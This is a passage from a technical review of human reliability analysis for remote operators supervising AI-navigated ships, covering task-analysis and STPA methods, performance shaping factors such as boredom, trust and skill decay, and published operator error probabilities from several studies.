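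An analyst can also list too many errors. If "does not see the boat" and "does not recognise the boat" describe the same lapse, its probability is added to the total twice. An analyst can also list causes as errors. In *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center*, Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2018) separate the errors an operator can commit from the reasons for them, which analysts represent with PSFs. Other researchers make this distinction differently. In a table that Cheng and colleagues compiled from earlier work, situation awareness (knowing what is happening around the ship and what it means) appears both as an error and as an influence on errors. An analyst who copied both entries could count the same lapse once as an error and again as a multiplier.

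For conventional ships, analysts can compile a list of possible errors from accident reports. One such list in the same table has 32 types of error, including improper lookout and leaving the safe route "for demonstration purposes". Hardly any such reports exist for remote operators, so analysts usually identify possible errors from the operators' tasks instead.

### The general collision-avoidance analysis

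*Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, 2019) starts with what operators ashore would have to do to avoid a collision. It uses hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into sub-goals and includes a "plan" for the order in which the operator must reach them. The paper then sorts the tasks with a model of how operators think and examines how each task could fail. The results are human failure events, the usual term in risk analysis for operator failures that can contribute to an accident.

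Cheng and colleagues count 22 errors in this analysis. The operator may fail to recognise an object, fail to identify the source of an alert, misread information or not ask for it. The operator may also give a wrong command, give a command late or not at all, or send it to the wrong ship. Most of these errors could happen on any bridge, but sending a command to the wrong ship is new because an officer on a bridge steers only one ship.

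The analysis is general enough to serve as a first checklist for almost any ROC. But it covers only the operator's tasks, and many of the operator's failures begin with what the ship did or did not send.

### Human-System Interaction in Autonomy, step by step

Ramos, Thieme and colleagues analysed the operator and the ship together in *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019), using a method they called Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA). Ramos and Thieme summarise how to apply it in the *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2019).

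The analyst first studies the ship and what its AI can do, and then draws an event sequence diagram. This is a branching chart that shows what can happen after a starting event, and in what order. A flowchart of questions about the ship's design and level of autonomy determines which events to include. For instance, if the AI cannot issue a takeover request, the diagram needs no event for the operator's response to one. The outcome of an event can be success, failure, or something in between, such as "inadequate".

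The diagram shows what can happen. The analyst next uses a concurrent task analysis to work out how it can happen. This consists of one hierarchical task analysis for each "agent", here the operator and the ship's software. Both agents have the same overall task, such as avoiding a collision. Each event in the diagram becomes a high-level task for the agent that mainly acts in it, and the analyst records in a table which event each task came from. The analyst then adds parallel tasks, which run continuously and do not appear in the diagram. These usually involve monitoring, gathering data or communicating.

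The analyst now divides the high-level tasks into smaller ones and needs to know when to stop. Ramos and Thieme give two rules:

1. Each basic task must belong to only one of three phases: information (collecting and pre-processing it), decision (assessing the situation and choosing what to do) or action.
2. If a task depends on the other agent, the analyst also divides it until the point of contact is visible as a task of its own.

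"Assess the target ship" breaks the first rule because the operator has to both read the target's position and judge whether it will pass clear. The analyst splits it into an information task and a decision task, and can stop there without listing steps as small as "look at the left-hand screen". The three phases come from a model of operators in nuclear power stations. Ramos and colleagues extended it to the ship's software so that the operator's and the software's tasks would be described at the same level of detail.

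The second rule produces what they call interface tasks. On the chart, one arrow leads out of the task that supplies something, and another leads into the task that needs it.

### From "target ship on collision course" to named errors

Suppose a remote operator is supervising three ships, and one of them meets a coaster crossing from starboard. The starting event is "target ship on collision course". On one path through the diagram, the AI detects the coaster, finds no safe manoeuvre and issues a takeover request. The operator takes over and orders a turn, and the ship carries it out. A simplified analysis of the operator's part might look like this:

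| Operator's basic task | Phase | Contact with the ship | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Information | Ship sends the request | Misses it, or notices it late |
| Identify which ship sent it | Information | Ship sends its identity | Attributes it to another ship |
| Find the coaster on radar and camera | Information | Ship sends sensor data | Misses the coaster, or misreads its bearing |
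| Judge whether it will pass clear | Decision | None | Underestimates the risk of collision |
| Choose a manoeuvre | Decision | None | Decides to cross the coaster's bow |
| Switch to remote control | Action | Ship accepts the switch | Forgets to switch, or switches late |
| Order the turn | Action | Ship receives the order | Sends it late, sends a wrong order, or sends it to the wrong ship |
| Check that the ship is turning | Information | Ship reports its heading | Does not notice that the turn has failed |

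The task analysis describes how to do each task correctly, so the analyst identifies possible errors by asking how each task could go wrong. The operator might omit it, do it late, do it badly, or do it to the wrong object. An example of the last error is "sends it to the wrong ship", which is possible only because the example has three ships.

The third column shows how a failure can spread from one part of the system to another. If the sensor data reach the ROC thirty seconds late, an operator who reads the screen correctly will still get the coaster's position wrong. An analyst looking only at the operator's tasks might record this as a misreading and recommend training, even though the fault lies in the data link.

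On another path, the AI never detects the coaster, so it makes no request. The first two rows then do not apply, and the outcome depends on whether the operator spots the coaster while monitoring. Monitoring is usually a parallel task, and Ramos and Thieme acknowledge that the choice of parallel tasks and the depth of the task division depend partly on the analyst. They call the method reproducible because it has a flowchart and rules, but they accept that different analysts may produce different task analyses and see some value in that flexibility. For unannounced failures, this flexibility is a weakness because the operator's most important task is among those for which the analyst has the least guidance.

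A year later, the same group extended the method with fault trees, in which the analyst starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of basic failures that could cause it. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues made the trees generic in *A generic approach to analysing failures in human – System interaction in autonomy* (2020), so that analysts can adapt them to different ship designs and levels of autonomy. Analysts then don't need to turn successes into failures from scratch. Cheng and colleagues later used H-SIA to choose which errors to measure in their ferry simulator.

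### Why one list has 22 errors and another has 190

*A novel system-theoretic approach for human-system collaboration safety* (Cheng, Utne and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with the same lead author as the ferry experiment, identified 190 human errors. That is 168 more than in the 2019 analysis, but much of the difference probably comes from scope and level of detail.

The 22 errors come from a general analysis of one task, collision avoidance. Cheng, Utne and colleagues covered two degrees of autonomy, remote control and remote supervision, defined the operational contexts, and included a model of human thinking in the analysis. Their errors are also narrower. The list of 22 has an entry for failing to check information, while their longer list has separate entries for failing to perceive information about other ships and about the ship's technical condition. With five kinds of information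 and two modes of control, for example, one general error would become ten.

Some of the added detail is valuable. One of the 190 errors is failing to evaluate how environmental conditions affect what the AI can do. This is a supervisor's error, since an officer steering by hand doesn't need to judge whether fog is too thick for an AI to handle. A designer could respond by displaying the AI's limits next to the current visibility. But an analyst who divided "wrong command" into finer types would not arrive at "command to the wrong ship" without picturing an operator with several ships.

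The level of detail also has to suit the method used to estimate the HEPs. Suppose an analyst gave every listed error HEART's nominal HEP of 0.003, which is for following a procedure with some checking, and treated the errors as independent. For the same operator doing the same job, the total failure probability would be 0.064 with a list of 22 errors and 0.435 with a list of 190. HEART's figure is for a whole task, so it suits neither list. THERP's tables give separate HEPs for small steps, so they are a closer match for finely divided tasks.

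### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

In a task analysis, the analyst asks what the operator must do. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, the analyst asks which commands could be dangerous and why someone or something might give them. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so an accident can happen even when no component has broken. It has four steps. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out scenarios that could lead to them. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

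- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025), in *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions*, applied STPA to a remotely controlled vessel. They defined four losses (life, property, the mission and the operator's reputation) and 12 hazards, such as loss of communication and misinterpretation of information. Their control diagram runs from the operator through the interface to the autonomous control system, and from there to the navigation system. They list 16 unsafe control actions, five of them on the operator's side:

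- The operator does not send a necessary command, because the interface has not supplied information in time.
- The operator cannot override the autonomous system, because the interface does not allow it.
- The operator misinterprets the data and sends a wrong command.
- The operator sends a wrong command because the interface is confusing.
- The operator sends a command at the wrong time, because the data arrived late.

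Four of the operator's five unsafe control actions trace back to the interface or the data. The second is hardly a human error, since the operator has noticed the danger, made the right decision and tried to act. A task analysis would list "switch to remote control" as a step the operator might forget or do late, and an analyst could easily overlook the possibility that the system would block the switch. The interface and the autonomous system account for the other 11 unsafe control actions, such as passing on an outdated command.

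The study also leaves the fourth category, stopping too soon or going on too long, empty for the operator. Handing control back to the AI before the ship is clear of danger would belong there. Commands to the wrong ship are also missing, as one would expect when the control diagram has only one ship. The scenarios in the last step of STPA should explain how an unsafe action comes about, but Hasbullah and Theotokatos put the causes into the actions themselves and mostly list consequences, such as a collision or an engine failure, as scenarios. They acknowledge that their reliance on secondary data may limit the accuracy and practical relevance of the results.

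*Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study that produced the 190 errors also applied STPA. Analysts therefore identified 190 human errors with one method in this family and five unsafe operator actions with another, so the count depends more on how finely they divided the work than on the method they chose.

STPA gives no probabilities, which is an advantage early in a design, when any figure would be a guess, but a drawback when a safety measure also introduces a risk. For example, Hasbullah and Theotokatos recommend making the operator confirm critical actions before the system carries them out. This could stop some wrong commands, but it would also delay correct ones, and the delay might matter more with two minutes left before a collision. To decide whether to require confirmation, a designer needs to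 know roughly how often operators send wrong commands and how often they run out of time.

In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) judged which of 15 methods could cover the hazards of a remote operation center (ROC). They concluded that STPA, with suitable extensions, could cover the data link, the interface, the operator, and hazards that arise while everything works as designed. They marked THERP and Petro-HRA as suitable for the operator only. These were preliminary expert judgements of whether each method applies, and they did not include ratings of how well. H-SIA was not among the 15 methods.

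### Classifying accidents that have not happened yet

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) includes the role of the operator's employer, which the lists so far barely cover. It sorts the causes of accidents into four levels. From the bottom up, these are unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The investigator starts from the act and works upwards. If an operator overlooked a boat at 03:00, the precondition might be fatigue. The supervisor might have known about the fatigue and left the operator on watch, and the company might have employed too few people to offer a replacement.

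An analyst who starts from a single operator's screen-based tasks will probably miss errors made at the levels above the operator. In the table that Cheng and colleagues compiled, one set of errors for autonomous ships includes "failure to correct known problem" and "supervisory violations". Both are failures by whoever manages the watch, and a louder alarm would not prevent them.

But HFACS only classifies accidents that have already happened, which is why Neurohr and colleagues leave it out of their comparison. Accidents on conventional ships are a poor substitute for accidents on AI-navigated ones, because investigators had no reason to look for errors in taking over from an AI.

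Researchers have identified possible errors by asking experts. Li and Yuen (2024), in *A human factor analysis of remote-control failure for maritime autonomous surface ships*, drew 31 human factors from published research and interviews and grouped them into ten categories using the HFACS scheme. They then sent questionnaires to specialists in ship operations and automation, and combined the answers with a Bayesian network. The specialists considered adverse mental states and adverse cognitive states the most threatening categories. This ranking reflects the specialists' beliefs, which may come partly from what they had read about boredom and overload in control rooms. Classifying real accidents, by contrast, can reveal factors that the investigator did not expect.

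Zhang and colleagues use HFACS differently. They first use STPA to find the unsafe control actions, then use the HFACS levels as prompts to look for causes. They argue that STPA is weak on mental and organisational causes, while HFACS has no model of how the parts of a system interact. The combined method needs no accident data, but the causes it suggests remain hypotheses until someone observes them in a working ROC.

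### Putting the lists together

The approaches can complement each other, for example in analysing an order sent to the wrong ship. In H-SIA, this is an error in an action task, at a point where the ship depends on the operator. With STPA, if the control diagram includes all three ships, the analyst would look at the feedback and might find that two ships have almost identical control panels, or that neither panel shows which ship accepted the order. Using the HFACS levels, the analyst would ask why a supervisor had given one operator two ships in heavy traffic at once.

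These findings belong in different parts of the calculation. The wrong-ship order is the error and receives an HEP. The similar panels are a PSF that raises the HEP. The supervisor's decision affects how often the operator has to handle two ships at once, and therefore how many opportunities there are for the error. If the analyst entered all three as separate errors, the estimate would count one failure three times. If the interface locks the operator out of control, that is an equipment failure, which has a failure rate for the interface and no HEP.

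## What changes when the operator supervises an AI, and do the methods account for it?

Most standard PSFs describe influences on people who operate the equipment themselves. A remote operator who supervises an AI may do very little for hours and then have to handle the one situation the AI cannot. Some conditions that matter in this job, such as boredom or too much trust in the AI, hardly appear in the older methods.

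### Bainbridge's argument

The underlying problem is older than crewless ships. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest tasks, but the least practice for them because the automation does the routine work.

An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. The sense of when and how strongly to act fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the task requires more skill than usual.

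Operators also need to understand the current state of the process, which takes time. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote operator whose ship is eight and a half minutes from a group of fishing boats does not have that long, although the traffic around one ship is probably easier to understand than a chemical plant.

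Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. A computer may also weigh more variables than a person can, and faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the designer installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, Bainbridge concludes, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

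This is mostly argument, with few measurements, and it does not apply equally to every watch. The half-hour limit fits a ship crossing an empty ocean better than one in a busy strait. A better AI may also still make a ship safer, even if the operator gets less practice at taking over. The ship in an earlier example had 40 takeovers a year with an HEP of 0.03, or 1.2 late takeovers a year. If a better AI cut the takeovers to four and lack of practice raised the HEP to 0.10, there would be 0.4 late takeovers a year. The HEP would have to exceed 0.3 before the ship was worse off. But an analyst who kept the old HEP would predict only 0.12 late takeovers a year, less than a third of the true figure.

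In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) applies Bainbridge's argument to ROCs. Operators who seldom intervene may lose their "ship sense", the feel for how a hull behaves in wind and waves, and may then have to respond to an alarm after a long idle period. Porathe asks whether they will need six seconds or six minutes to catch up. A bridge officer who has followed the situation as it developed might need only seconds, but someone who has been busy with another ship is more likely to need minutes. These are a designer's expectations, which Porathe did not test with operators.

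An earlier concept paper, Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), uses the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447 as a warning. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic at night, the automation handed control to the pilots, and they could not make sense of their displays. All 228 people on board died. Some critics blamed a loss of basic flying skills, but the confusing displays make it hard to say how much skill decay contributed.

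### How each factor affects the operator

More information improves an operator's performance up to a point, after which performance falls quickly. Ramos and colleagues expect overload mainly when one operator watches several ships, but a single ship could cause it too, because the displays have to replace much of what an officer on board would see and feel. Porathe adds that a display that is clear in calm conditions can overwhelm the operator once things go wrong, when the operator's attention narrows to one part of the problem.

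Having too little to do causes boredom, which lowers alertness and tempts the operator to do something more interesting. Ramos and colleagues cite a study in which 92% of unmanned aircraft operators reported moderate to total boredom. This indicates how common boredom is, but not how many errors it causes. Boredom and overload can occur on the same watch, so an analyst who gives the whole watch one workload rating may average the two and call the workload normal.

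Situation awareness can fail at three levels. The operator may not see an unlit boat, may see it but take it for wave clutter, or may recognise it without realising that it will soon be in the ship's path. Ramos and colleagues point out that people are less aware of changes they did not make themselves. An operator who did not order the last turn may not know why the ship is on its present course, and has to work that out before choosing the next one.

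Another form of skill decay occurs in a ROC with a mixed fleet, where an operator who switches between ships that turn and stop differently may forget which one needs more room.

An officer on a bridge feels the ship slam into the waves and knows to slow down, but a remote operator has to get the same information from a number or a camera image. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, expects operators to depend more on the technology because they lack these physical cues. If a motion sensor fails, the operator can't feel that its reading is wrong. Similarly, operators of some new nuclear reactors will have few physical cues and will rely entirely on displays, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*. Moving ashore does, however, end seasickness and should reduce fatigue from broken sleep.

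An operator who trusts the AI too much stops checking it, while one who trusts it too little intervenes unnecessarily or checks so closely that the work becomes exhausting. The right amount of trust depends on how reliable the AI is in the situation. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, asked seafarers and nautical students to rate a simulated collision-avoidance assistant, and received 66 complete responses. Respondents trusted the assistant about as much after an encounter in dense traffic as after a simple one. But it gave correct advice in both, so the survey cannot show whether they would have trusted it less when it was wrong. In written comments, some worried about over-reliance, faulty sensor data, and junior officers who never learn to judge traffic for themselves.

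### A takeover request and an unannounced failure are different tasks

*Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2024) calls a takeover "passive" if it follows a request and "proactive" if it follows an unannounced failure.

| | After a takeover request | After an unannounced failure |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the task | An alert | Nothing the operator can count on |
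| What the operator must do first | Identify the ship and catch up with the situation | Keep checking, notice a discrepancy and conclude that the AI is wrong |
| Main PSFs | Alarm design, available time, information overload, work on other ships | Boredom, time on watch, trust, access to radar and camera data that the AI has not filtered |
| Typical failure | Acting too late or choosing the wrong manoeuvre | Never noticing, or noticing too late to act |

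The same PSF can affect each task differently. Three extra minutes help an operator who is diagnosing the cause of an alert, but may make no difference to one who is not looking at the right ship. Low trust may make an operator slower to use good information after a request, but may also help them catch an unannounced failure.

The absence of an alert also influences the operator. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes how nuclear safety reviewers who use AI may fail to act because it has flagged nothing. They take the lack of a flag as evidence of safety, even if the AI is simply unable to detect the problem. A remote operator could make the same mistake when the screen shows no alerts.

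Some events combine the two tasks. Suppose the AI issues a request because it cannot find a course past four fishing boats, but it has already classified a fifth, unlit boat as clutter. The operator receives an alert but still has to discover the unannounced failure. Porathe points out that a display designed to update the operator quickly depends on the AI's diagnosis of the problem. If the diagnosis is wrong, the display shows irrelevant information and the operator loses time.

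Alerts can also fail to convey the danger. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. That afternoon, its generators shut down automatically in a storm off Norway, leaving 1,373 people on a ship drifting towards rocks. Porathe, writing before investigators published their final report, suspects that the engine crew did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown.

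An analyst should therefore estimate separate human error probabilities (HEPs) for announced and unannounced failures. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of the failures in a simulator study are announced, and that operators err in 2% of those and 40% of the unannounced ones. The pooled HEP is 0.058, which is almost three times too high for announced failures and about seven times too low for unannounced ones.

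*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) finds that the unsafe operator actions it covers are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. This may partly reflect how analysts search for errors, because a handover involves specific commands that can go wrong and monitoring involves hardly any.

### What learned systems add

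Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and warned that their failures can go unnoticed. For example, an autopilot that corrects for a growing steering fault could keep the ship on its planned track until the rudder can move no further. Until then, an operator watching only the track would see nothing wrong.

Learned perception can also hide errors by producing a chart that looks normal. Any operator would notice a dead radar because its screen is blank, but if an image classifier mistakes a boat for a wave, the chart just omits the boat. The operator can find the error only by comparing the chart with another source, and has no particular reason to do so at that moment.

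The operator also cannot see why the AI reached its conclusion. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, note that deep-learning systems have millions or billions of parameters, which makes their decisions hard to explain and their behaviour hard to predict. A rule-following planner may be able to show which collision rule it applied, but that does not explain why the perception software discarded an echo. Explanations do not always help. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh describe a nuclear control-room study in which making automation more transparent improved performance when the automation controlled single components, but showed no benefit when it controlled the whole system.

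Learned systems can also change while the operator's job description stays the same. Skogstad and colleagues warn that an analysis soon goes out of date if the system keeps learning. A manufacturer can freeze the software between updates, but each update may still change which situations the AI handles badly. Suppose operators have learned that the AI often misjudges tugs with a tow, and watch it closely whenever one appears. An update fixes that fault but makes the AI worse at spotting small boats in low sun. The operators' habits and level of trust are unchanged but now suit the AI less well, and an HEP measured before the update applies to a different task.

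### What the five traditional methods cover

In a 2023 review, de Abreu and colleagues compared the original versions of five methods on four of these factors. The table shows how each method treats them.

| Method | Information overload | Situation awareness | Skill decay | Boredom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESEO | None found | None found | Indirect | None found |
| THERP | Discussed without numbers | Discussed without numbers | Discussed without numbers | Discussed without numbers |
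| HEART | Numerical | Partial, numerical | Numerical | Numerical |
| CREAM | Numerical | None found | Indirect, numerical | None found |
| SPAR-H | Indirect, numerical | None found | Indirect, numerical | None found |

HEART performs best because its long list of error-producing conditions includes overload, unfamiliarity, prolonged inactivity and tasks with little meaning. It covers situation awareness only partly, through a mismatch between perceived and real risk. De Abreu and colleagues suggest HEART as a starting point for a maritime method and call for validation with simulator data.

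The review establishes whether a method has an entry for each factor, but not whether the entry's number is right for a ROC. HEART's entry for unfamiliarity, which has the method's largest multiplier, is a loose match for skill decay, because an operator can recognise a situation and still be out of practice at handling it. The review may rate THERP slightly too harshly on boredom, because Swain and Guttmann's stress table doubles HEPs when the task load is very low. The review also mentions over-trust and under-trust as factors, but does not rate the methods on them.

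A missing entry for situation awareness may not be a defect. As Ramos and colleagues explain, most methods treat situation awareness as a result of other PSFs, such as training, fatigue and the interface, so adding a separate multiplier for it could count the effect of a poor display twice.

Omitting boredom is more serious if experts are right about the importance of the operator's mental state. In *On the Influence of Human Factors on Safety of Remotely-Controlled Merchant Vessels*, Wróbel, Gil and Chae (2021) asked 32 specialists how strongly various causes of accidents influence one another. The operator's mental and physical condition was the most prominent factor in the resulting network. These results are opinions about remotely controlled ships in general, and 19 of the 32 specialists were from South Korea.

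### Can existing PSFs stand in for the missing ones?

Skogstad and colleagues think older methods such as SPAR-H could account for an AI through their existing PSFs. SPAR-H's interface PSF includes the adequacy of software, an AI that is hard to understand could count as complexity, and poor preparation for working with it could count as inadequate training. But they point out that nobody set the PSF values with AI in mind.

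The substitution works best where the mechanism is similar. Missing physical cues depend largely on what the interface supplies, so SPAR-H's interface PSF can reasonably account for them. Skill decay fits less well. A former captain with twenty years at sea would normally rate as highly experienced, which halves the diagnosis HEP from 0.01 to 0.005. If that captain has not manoeuvred a ship for two years, the analyst might instead choose "low", which gives 0.10. SPAR-H's guidance mentions the time since training, but its multipliers do not distinguish an expert who is out of practice from a beginner.

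In SPAR-H, information overload can be scored as stress, as Ramos and colleagues do, or as complexity, as de Abreu and colleagues do. High stress doubles the diagnosis HEP to 0.02, high complexity raises it to 0.05, and an analyst who used both would get 0.10. Boredom can produce the same three values, because Ramos and colleagues link it to both stress and fitness for duty. By contrast, Bell and Williams' HEART multiplier for boredom is only about 1.4. Scoring boredom as "high stress" also hides its cause, and could lead a manager to reduce the workload of someone who already has too little to do.

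Unannounced failures are the hardest for these methods to handle. Suppose the AI has removed the unlit boat from the chart, but the boat still shows on the raw radar. One analyst might rate the interface as nominal because all the data are available, which gives a diagnosis HEP of 0.01. Another might rate it poor (0.10), and a third misleading (0.50). Each rating is defensible, but none includes the chance that the operator is not looking at that ship.

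The ratings are also fixed, whereas trust and skill change over months. Skogstad and colleagues imagine a supervisor's job becoming "99.9999% boredom and 0.0001% not realizing you should have taken control", and warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic about it. Analysts can still use existing PSFs for a first estimate, provided they state which PSF represents which factor and try the alternatives.

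### Proposals for new PSFs

Most proposals for PSFs specific to automation come from nuclear power and road vehicles. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh want HRA methods to include the level of automation, its transparency and the operator's trust in it. They point out that existing methods consider trust between colleagues or in an organisation, but rarely trust in a machine. In *Needs for change of human reliability analysis for new advanced reactors* (2024), Arigi and Bye also argue that highly automated reactors will change the operator's role enough to require changes in HRA.

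Chen and Zhang (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, include the level of automation, scored on a five-step scale from low to high, among the influences on a nuclear operator's situation awareness. This score leaves out how well the automation works. An undated wiki page on nuclear operations, *Performance shaping factors*, proposes two performance shaping factors that would fill this gap: the AI's reliability for the specific type of task, and how closely the operator's trust matches that reliability. The page acknowledges that the values of both factors still lack an empirical basis.

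Road-vehicle researchers have started to collect some of the evidence. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats trust, attention and task load as PSFs and follows how trust changes over repeated takeovers in a driving simulator. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* describes related work that uses a Bayesian network to connect human and system factors with takeover performance. The structure of these models could suit a ROC, but their numbers would not transfer directly, because a driver sits in the vehicle, feels it move and has only one vehicle to watch.

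Trust is also difficult to turn into a PSF because the analyst cannot observe it. *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* (2025) criticises the usual reliance on surveys and qualitative judgement, which do little to help engineers predict behaviour, and models trust as something that changes over time. Ramos and colleagues recommend pairing every unobservable PSF with observable behaviour. For trust in a ship's AI, this might be how often the operator opens the raw radar picture without an alert, or overrides a plan that later proves sound. Even with such a measure, the analyst would need one multiplier for the effect of high trust on responding to a takeover request and another for its effect on detecting an unannounced failure, and would have to check both after a major software update.

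## What error probabilities have been published for remote ship operators?

Researchers have published numerical estimates for remote ship operators since at least 2020. Across six studies, human error probabilities (HEPs) range from 0.00002 for docking a ship to 0.71 for preventing too many passengers from boarding a ferry. Depending on the study, the estimate may cover a single task, one stage of an emergency, a whole operation or a voyage. One of the studies scores risks without estimating a probability.

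### Nine errors by a ferry operator

In the master's thesis *Human Reliability Analysis of a safety operator on an autonomous passenger ferry*, Gargadennec (2023) applied SPAR-H to milliAmpere2, an 8.5-metre ferry that takes up to 12 passengers across an 85-metre channel in Trondheim. A safety operator rode on the ferry during its 2022 trials with passengers, and the company Zeabuz hopes to move that job ashore. Gargadennec discussed the operator's tasks with Zeabuz twice a month and identified nine possible errors. Gargadennec rated the PSFs for each error once for an operator on board and once for an operator in a ROC.

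| Error | HEP on board | HEP ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot find the charging cable | 0.005 | Task not possible |
| Cannot connect the charging cable | 0.005 | Task not possible |
| Cannot limit the number of passengers | 0.167 | 0.706 |
| Cannot persuade extra passengers to leave | 0.167 | 0.706 |
| Misses an error message before departure | 0.548 | 0.030 |
| Departs without enough battery | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
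| Manages the speed badly after a takeover | 0.231 | 0.429 |
| Keeps a poor lookout after a takeover | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| Steers badly after a takeover | 0.286 | 0.546 |

(Gargadennec's own summary lists 0.005 ashore for the two cable errors, although the thesis explains that nobody can do these tasks from a control room.)

The passenger errors show where such high values come from. SPAR-H's nominal HEP for an action is 0.001. For the operator ashore, Gargadennec rated stress as high (×2), complexity as moderate (×2), experience as low (×3 for an action), procedures as incomplete (×20) and the interface as poor (×10). The product of these multipliers is 2,400, and the adjustment formula then gives an HEP of 0.706. For the operator on board, the product is only 200, even though Gargadennec rated procedures there as missing (×50). If procedures were also missing at the ROC, the HEP there would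 be 0.86.

Missing an error message is the only error that becomes much less likely ashore, but that result depends heavily on two choices in the analysis. Gargadennec treated this task as a diagnosis but used the multiplier of 3 for low experience, which in SPAR-H applies only to actions. The multiplier for diagnosis is 10, which would raise the HEP ashore from 0.03 to 0.10. Gargadennec also assumed that the operator ashore has more time to react. With the correct multiplier and no extra time, the HEP ashore would be 0.50.

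The takeover error probabilities are doubtful for a different reason. After a takeover, the operator has to manage speed, lookout and steering at once. If errors in these three tasks were independent, an operator on board would make at least one in 61% of takeovers, and an operator ashore in 90%. These rates are hard to believe for a trained person handling a small ferry at no more than five knots. The probabilities are more useful for identifying which tasks need attention, and Gargadennec uses them this way, recommending a system to control passenger numbers and more practice in remote steering.

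Gargadennec acknowledges that the ratings for Zeabuz's ROC were guesses, because Zeabuz had not yet developed it. Only one person rated the PSFs, and Gargadennec recommends having several people rate them.

### Twenty-one steps of a remote voyage

Liu, Aydin and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of human-machine interface (HMI) operational errors for maritime autonomous surface ships*, divided a voyage under remote control into 21 sub-tasks, from checking that the operator is fit for work to reviewing the voyage after docking. They used the Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM), in which experts rate how favourable the conditions are for each task. Five experts, three ship's masters and two academics, rated six PSFs from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). They also judged the importance of each PSF in words such as "high", which Liu and colleagues converted into weights. The rest is a short calculation:

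Index = sum of (weight × rating) over the six PSFs

log₁₀(HEP) = *a* × index + *b*

The published results imply that *a* is about −2 and *b* about 7.1. A drop of half a point in the index therefore multiplies the HEP by ten, so small disagreements between experts on a nine-point scale can change the result greatly. Liu and colleagues derived the two constants from the tasks with the highest and lowest index values, but cite no measured error rates for those tasks.

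The highest HEP, 0.171, is for setting the route and updating the system to match it. Continuous collision avoidance follows at 0.149, and reporting the arrival time to the harbour at 0.111. The lowest, 0.00002, is for docking "with full cautions". It is odd that an operator should be about 5,000 times as likely to make an error when reporting an arrival time as when docking a ship remotely. This may be because some experts misread the scale. They gave docking a 7 for complexity, which should mean that the task is simple, but an expert could easily have used it to mean very complex.

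Liu and colleagues checked their SLIM results with CREAM, again using three masters and two academics, and call the two sets "almost similar". That is fair for the three largest HEPs, but six of the 21 pairs differ by more than a factor of ten. The largest gap is for monitoring the ship and dealing with alerts, the sub-task closest to supervising an AI. The SLIM estimate for it is 0.0037, about 170 times the CREAM estimate of 0.00002.

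The average HEP across the 21 sub-tasks is 0.0285, which Liu and colleagues describe as quite low. However, an operator has to complete most of the sub-tasks on every voyage. If all 21 were necessary and the errors independent, 47% of voyages would include at least one error. The CREAM values give a similar total, 50%, even though they differ on monitoring, because the three largest HEPs dominate both totals.

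### Three stages of an emergency

In *Prediction Model of Human Error Probability in Autonomous Cargo Ships*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated the probability of operator error when responding to an emergency on a remotely navigated cargo ship. They drew the response as a THERP event tree, then built a Bayesian network for its three stages of perception, decision and execution.

Their network needs the probability of each root cause, meaning a cause with no further causes in the diagram, and the probability of each effect given its causes. Zhang and colleagues obtained both from experts, using fuzzy sets to turn verbal judgements into numbers. For example, the fuzzy set for "unlikely" might cover probabilities from 0 to 0.3, with 0.1 as the most typical value. The analyst combines the experts' sets and reduces the result to a single probability.

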